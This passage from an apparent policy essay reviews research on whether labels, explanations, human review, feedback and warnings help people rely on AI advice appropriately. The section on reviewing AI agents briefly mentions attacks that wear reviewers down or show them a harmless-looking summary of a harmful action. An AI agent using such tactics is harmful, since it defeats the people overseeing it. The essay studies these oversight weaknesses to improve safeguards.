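The AI label lowered the radiologists' ratings by 0.53 points, about half as much as an actual mistake did (1.00 points). But the label did not significantly change how much the quality of the advice affected performance. Radiologists performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better.

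Lobel cites the ratings but not the diagnoses, which weaken her case. If disclosure made doctors reject good advice, the radiologists who believed the advice came from an AI should have made more mistakes when it was right. Gaube and colleagues found no clear sign of that. The label didn't help doctors catch the bad advice either, which equally weakens the case that labels protect patients. A small effect in either direction remains possible. No group diagnosed the cases without advice, so we can't tell how many wrong diagnoses were due to the bad advice and how many to difficult X-rays.

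The better argument for disclosure is that it gives people some control over decisions about them, whether or not it calibrates their trust. A claimant who doesn't know that a score flagged her can't ask how often the score is wrong, or notice that it has flagged her neighbours for the same reason. Lobel accepts that people who know about the machine can demand a human instead. They can also contest the result, which is why Quebec combines its duty to inform with a right to present one's case. A person may reasonably want this control even if disclosure makes her more suspicious of a good tool.

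Hiding the machine's role to keep her trust would also misplace that trust. She might accept a refusal because she thinks an experienced clerk has read her file, when no clerk has looked at it.

Lobel would ask how much accuracy such a right would sacrifice. Her evidence is mostly about people who use advice, whereas the argument from contestability is about people affected by the decision. A hospital could tell every patient that it uses AI without labelling each suggestion shown to its radiologists. Patients would then have grounds for complaint, and no label could distort the radiologists' judgement.

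### Explaining how the tool works

An explanation ought to do more than a label, because a clerk who can see why the score flagged a claim may notice when the reason is bad.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this hope by asking people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction, including how it weighed the number of bathrooms, while others saw only the result. Those who saw the workings didn't follow the model more closely. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, perhaps, as Lobel reports, because they had too much information to take in.

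Professionals are sometimes less willing to accept an algorithm's recommendations when they can see how it works. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes a field experiment at Tapestry, which owns several lifestyle brands. Its product allocators decide how many items to send to each store. Some got recommendations from an algorithm they could inspect, and others from one they couldn't. The allocators were more willing to accept the opaque algorithm. When they could inspect the workings, they tried to troubleshoot them and sometimes overruled the recommendation.

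We can't tell from the rate of overruling whether the allocators were right. If 15 in every 100 recommendations were bad, and seeing the workings led staff to overrule 20 instead of 10, the extra 10 might be bad recommendations they caught or good ones they rejected. Staff were also readier to accept the opaque algorithm because they knew their peers had helped develop and test it, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of transparency. Testing by colleagues who know the stores is some evidence of quality, so part of the staff's greater trust in that algorithm may have been justified.

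People who saw a model's workings corrected it less in the first set of experiments and more in the second. Experience may explain the difference. Product allocators have opinions about what sells in each store, which give them grounds to disagree with a formula, while people estimating flat prices for an experiment probably have fewer. Seeing the workings does not seem to have directed people's scepticism at the model's worst outputs in either set of experiments.

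Medical experiments offer slightly more evidence that explanations help doctors use good AI advice than that they help doctors reject bad advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) suggests that explanations can reduce under-reliance among doctors who lack specialist training. But a benefit from correct advice doesn't show that explanations help doctors recognize incorrect advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), explanations didn't significantly increase how closely doctors followed the AI's suggestions. Some doctors said that the factors it listed as important made no physiological sense. The same paper describes an earlier trial of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations didn't protect doctors from recommendations that the researchers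 had deliberately made poor.

In a more favourable result, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that people used automated advice more accurately when it was more transparent, though telling them how confident the automation was didn't help. Greater transparency also raised their trust, but only when they had no information about confidence. Because their decisions improved too, this is better evidence that transparency helps than a rise in trust alone would be. The flat-price experiments therefore don't show that transparency always backfires.

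Some explanations raise trust without helping people check anything. In another experiment that Lobel cites, a program was better than people's friends and partners at predicting which jokes they would find funny, but people still didn't trust it. They preferred it more when the researchers told them to think of it as a tool that could "poll thousands of people" about each joke. Lobel thinks such lessons about framing could be invaluable to policymakers. The program deserved more trust than it got, so raising trust was an improvement. However, the explanation was the same for every joke, so it couldn't help anyone spot the jokes that people wouldn't find funny, and the supplier of a much worse program could truthfully use the same words.

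An explanation is useful to a clerk when she can check it against the claim in front of her. A general explanation of how the score works can at most help her judge how far to trust the score on average.

A supplier can also state a tool's limits. In the melanoma study described earlier, Ventura and colleagues compared several ways of introducing the program. The introduction that described the program's weaknesses had small and inconsistent effects. Whether people first saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions made no difference. The introductions explained about 3% of the variation in how well people's trust in each prediction matched the program's performance, while the set of 15 images they saw explained about 31%. The study asked people how much they trusted the predictions, not what they would do about a suspicious mole, so it can't show whether knowing the limits would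 change their decisions.

### Requiring a person to review the decision

The oldest of the EU's safeguards is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, its main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

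Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and compared what they expect of human overseers with research on how overseers behave. Green argued that the policies mistakenly assume a person can notice when an algorithm is wrong or unfair and correct it. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Requiring human review then makes things worse, because it reassures everyone that a faulty tool is safe to use and gives the agency somebody to blame when the tool fails.

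Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could examine both before the agency went ahead.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination by AI. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory recommendations as the fair ones, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. When they decided without AI, their own prejudices affected the results. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

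This is close to a direct test of what the law expects, and the overseers failed it. The result fits the evidence that people working with a tool better than they are usually do worse than the tool alone, and that most bail judges override an algorithm badly. But a minority of those judges overrode it well, so Green should conclude that an agency can't assume its employees are good at oversight, not that people are incapable of it.

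### Reviewing AI agents

Reviewers of AI agents face a harder task, because an agent may take hundreds of steps instead of producing one score. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and a careful check takes two minutes, the reviewer will spend six hours and forty minutes on checks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call the usual result "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving requests but stop paying close attention. The reviewer is often the user, who wants the job finished and has little reason to interrupt the agent.

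Mitchell and her colleagues also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". This develops the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared to step in when she is most needed. Mitchell and her colleagues cite studies in which experienced programmers relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan said, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault, which are the cases the reviewer was meant to catch.

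Mitchell and colleagues argue a position, and much of their evidence about agents comes from early studies and users' own accounts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most work on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual. So the evidence that reviewers get fatigued is fairly good, but nobody has yet measured how fast people who review agents lose their skill.

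Fatigue also makes approvals hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers that someone who repeatedly approves the same request may be tired of being asked and may not want to give the agent permanent permission. An agent that learned from those approvals would mistake fatigue for trust. Attackers could also exploit the habit of approving requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

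### Making review work

Defenders of human review can reply that reviewers have mostly failed under bad conditions, and that an office can change the conditions.

Human reviewers need time, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer, after which the office must pause the less important agents or find more staff. It would also let automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, so that people review only serious, unusual or uncertain ones. Microsoft has argued for something similar. This saves reviewers a lot of attention, but it relies on the system to recognise which actions are uncertain. If an agent is confident but wrong about a routine action, no reviewer will see it.

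Others would change how closely people supervise algorithms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between approving every decision, monitoring a system to step in when something looks wrong, and reviewing its overall record. Approving every decision offers the most control, but people start rubber-stamping when there are too many. Reviewing the record works for any number of decisions, but a problem may harm many people before the reviewer sees it. A benefits office could combine the two by having clerks approve every decision to stop a payment and review only the overall record of decisions to grant one.

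Reviewers also need authority. A reviewer who sees an agent deleting the wrong files needs the power to stop it and restore them without first persuading a manager. She also needs incentives that don't punish her for using that power. If an office judges clerks by how many claims they close, a clerk who spends twenty minutes on a suspicious flag hurts her own record. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment who favoured their employers' interests may have been responding to their incentives.

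Finally, an office can test whether human review works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long reviewers take over each approval and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and checking a sample of their decisions. If approvals are only a formality, the agent is more independent in practice than the office's policy specifies. But these figures can be hard to interpret. If a reviewer rejects only 1 proposal in 100, the reviewer may be careless or the agent may be very good.

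Planted errors give a clearer answer. The office mixes proposals it knows are wrong in with the real ones, blocks the wrong ones from taking effect, and counts how many its reviewers catch. This measures over-reliance directly, but a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The office should therefore also plant proposals that are correct but look odd, and count how many of those the reviewers reject. If one reviewer catches 9 of 10 planted errors but rejects 8 of 10 correct proposals, and another catches 7 errors and rejects 1 correct proposal, the second is much better at telling right from wrong proposals. The first would still score higher if the office counted only the errors caught.

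Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers between jobs, training them to recognise their own fatigue, and building deliberate pauses into the software. All these measures are plausible, but few have much direct evidence behind them. Testing reviewers with planted errors is useful even if it doesn't improve their performance, because if they miss most of the errors, the office learns that human review is providing little protection.

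### Letting people adjust the result

In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey built on their earlier work on algorithm aversion by testing a way to reduce it. They again asked people to choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's, but let some of them modify the algorithm's forecasts. Lobel reports that people with even slight control were more likely to use the algorithm. They were also more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe the algorithm was superior, and more likely to choose an algorithm afterwards. How much they could change the forecasts made little difference to the algorithm's appeal.

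In these experiments, people's use of the algorithm became more appropriate, in that they forecast more accurately when they used it more, because it was better than they were. The tight limits on changes also kept people from doing much harm. If an algorithm's forecasts are wrong by 10 points on average and a person can move each one by at most 2, the average error can't exceed 12. Someone whose own forecasts are wrong by 15 on average does better by using the algorithm, however badly she adjusts its forecasts.

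If an algorithm forecasts worse than the person using it, she would do better to ignore it than to adjust it slightly. When its forecasts are wrong by 20 points on average, for example, moving each by 2 can't bring the average error below 18. Since people cared so little about how much they could change the forecasts, they were probably responding to the feeling of control rather than a real ability to correct mistakes. That feeling would be just as attractive in a bad algorithm, so a supplier could sell one using the same method that Dietvorst and his colleagues found for getting people to use a good one.

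### Teaching people to judge

Governments often propose education as the general remedy. Lobel thinks digital literacy should be a national strategy, and the AI Act's weakened Article 4 still asks organisations to support it.

Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that schools should teach calibrated trust as an aim in its own right. In their example, pupils sort animal picture cards, draw the rules they used as a decision tree, and then write the tree as code. Pupils who have built a classifier and seen it make mistakes should have a better idea of when other classifiers will fail. Haritz, Krone and Liebig also cite a review of 126 school activities about machine learning. In almost 60% of the entries on its most common technique, pupils only used or ran a ready-made model, and just two entries were open-ended exercises in creating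 one. Pupils who train an image classifier by pressing a button may learn that AI is easy to use without learning when to doubt it.

Haritz and his colleagues don't test whether their method makes people rely on AI more appropriately. They cite research in which AI literacy tends to reduce trust in systems whose workings people can't see, and recognising a system's practical value tends to increase reliance on it. Both findings concern how much people trust AI, not whether that trust is warranted. A course that made everybody more sceptical would reduce over-reliance on bad tools but increase under-reliance on good ones, and it might still count as a success on a test of "AI literacy". A fairer test would give students correct and incorrect AI outputs and score how well they told them apart.

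### Judging the case first

A simpler way to change behaviour is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, and it counters anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. According to Ventura and colleagues, experiments have found that judging first reduces over-reliance and can improve how well people and AI perform together, even when the AI also gives explanations. The physicians in the X-ray experiment, by contrast, saw the suggestion along with the image. Gaube and colleagues suggest that giving AI advice only on request might reduce over-reliance.

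The method has drawbacks. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) notes that participants in a 2021 experiment gave worse ratings to the versions that forced them to think, and it warns that such measures take time and may lead people to reject useful help. Rejecting useful help is a real danger for a clerk whose tool is much better than she is, because once she has written down that a claim is honest, she may defend her answer against a correct flag. The method is worth the time only in tasks where a person can often catch the tool's mistakes.

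Her first answers would also give the office the record that it usually lacks, and needs for measuring over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

### Learning from results, and warnings on the screen

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people can also learn from experience how far to trust a tool, if somebody tells them the right answers. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that tried to persuade them of an answer. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people on the fifth.

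| | Assistant always right so far | Assistant always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| People didn't learn the right answers | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

With feedback, people followed the good assistant about three times as often as the bad one. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong remained about as persuasive as the one that had always been right. People generally relied on an assistant from the start, rather than gradually learning to trust it, and stopped only when they had evidence that it was wrong.

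The questions were unusually hard to judge. A separate group of students had got 47% of them right, slightly worse than a coin toss, so participants had little knowledge of their own to test the assistant against. Jones and colleagues mention earlier research in which people learned to discount a poor adviser without feedback, for example when its guesses were much worse than their own. An experienced clerk might therefore notice without feedback that a fraud score was much less accurate than her own judgment, but she would probably miss a small difference.

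Of the measures considered here, feedback has the clearest evidence of helping people tell a good adviser from a bad one. Shaw and Nave similarly found that payment and immediate feedback led people to reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers. Many offices fail to provide feedback. An office could investigate a random sample of claims, including some that nobody flagged, and tell its clerks the results each month.

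Warnings are easier to add, and many chatbots carry a standing reminder that they make mistakes. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to improve on this with a chatbot that warned people only when they seemed to need it. The program estimated how much each user trusted it, mainly from whether they accepted its answers, and compared this with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. If the user's trust seemed too high, it displayed a message asking them to check the output carefully. On 21 of the 26 occasions when that message appeared without any other intervention, the user's estimated trust didn't change.

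The trial had only 15 participants and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence that warnings fail. It better illustrates how hard it is to target warnings correctly. Ding and colleagues set the program's starting trustworthiness at 0.925 out of 1 because its underlying language model had scored 92.5% on a general knowledge test. As a result, the program classed every user as too distrustful before it had answered any questions. It counted a lawyer's sensible initial doubts about its knowledge of employment law as an error.

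### The measures compared

The table shows how each measure affects the two errors, but there are other reasons to adopt these measures. Disclosure, for instance, may be worth having just to support appeals.

| Measure | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing that a machine is involved | No clear effect on diagnoses | Lower ratings from radiologists, but no clear effect on diagnoses | Moderate: 265 physicians, but only two wrong suggestions each |
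| Explaining the output | Mixed; sometimes makes large errors harder to spot | Sometimes reduced, when the advice is right | Moderate: many experiments with conflicting results |
| Stating limits or confidence | Unknown; small, inconsistent effects on stated trust | Unknown | Weak |
| Human review of a score | Often fails to catch errors or discrimination | Can increase when reviewers override a better tool | Fairly strong |
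| Human approval of an agent's steps | Probably worsens as requests multiply | Little studied | Weak, but growing |
| Testing reviewers with planted cases | Reveals it | Reveals it only if some planted cases are correct | Sound in principle, little tested |
| Letting people adjust the output | Could increase if the tool is bad | Reduced when the tool is good | Good on use, weak on whether use is appropriate |
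| Teaching AI literacy | Unknown | Unknown | Very weak |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Reduced | May increase | Moderate |
| Feedback on right answers | Reduced | Probably reduced | Good in the laboratory, little tested at work |
| Fixed warnings on the screen | Little visible effect | Little visible effect | Very weak: 15 people |
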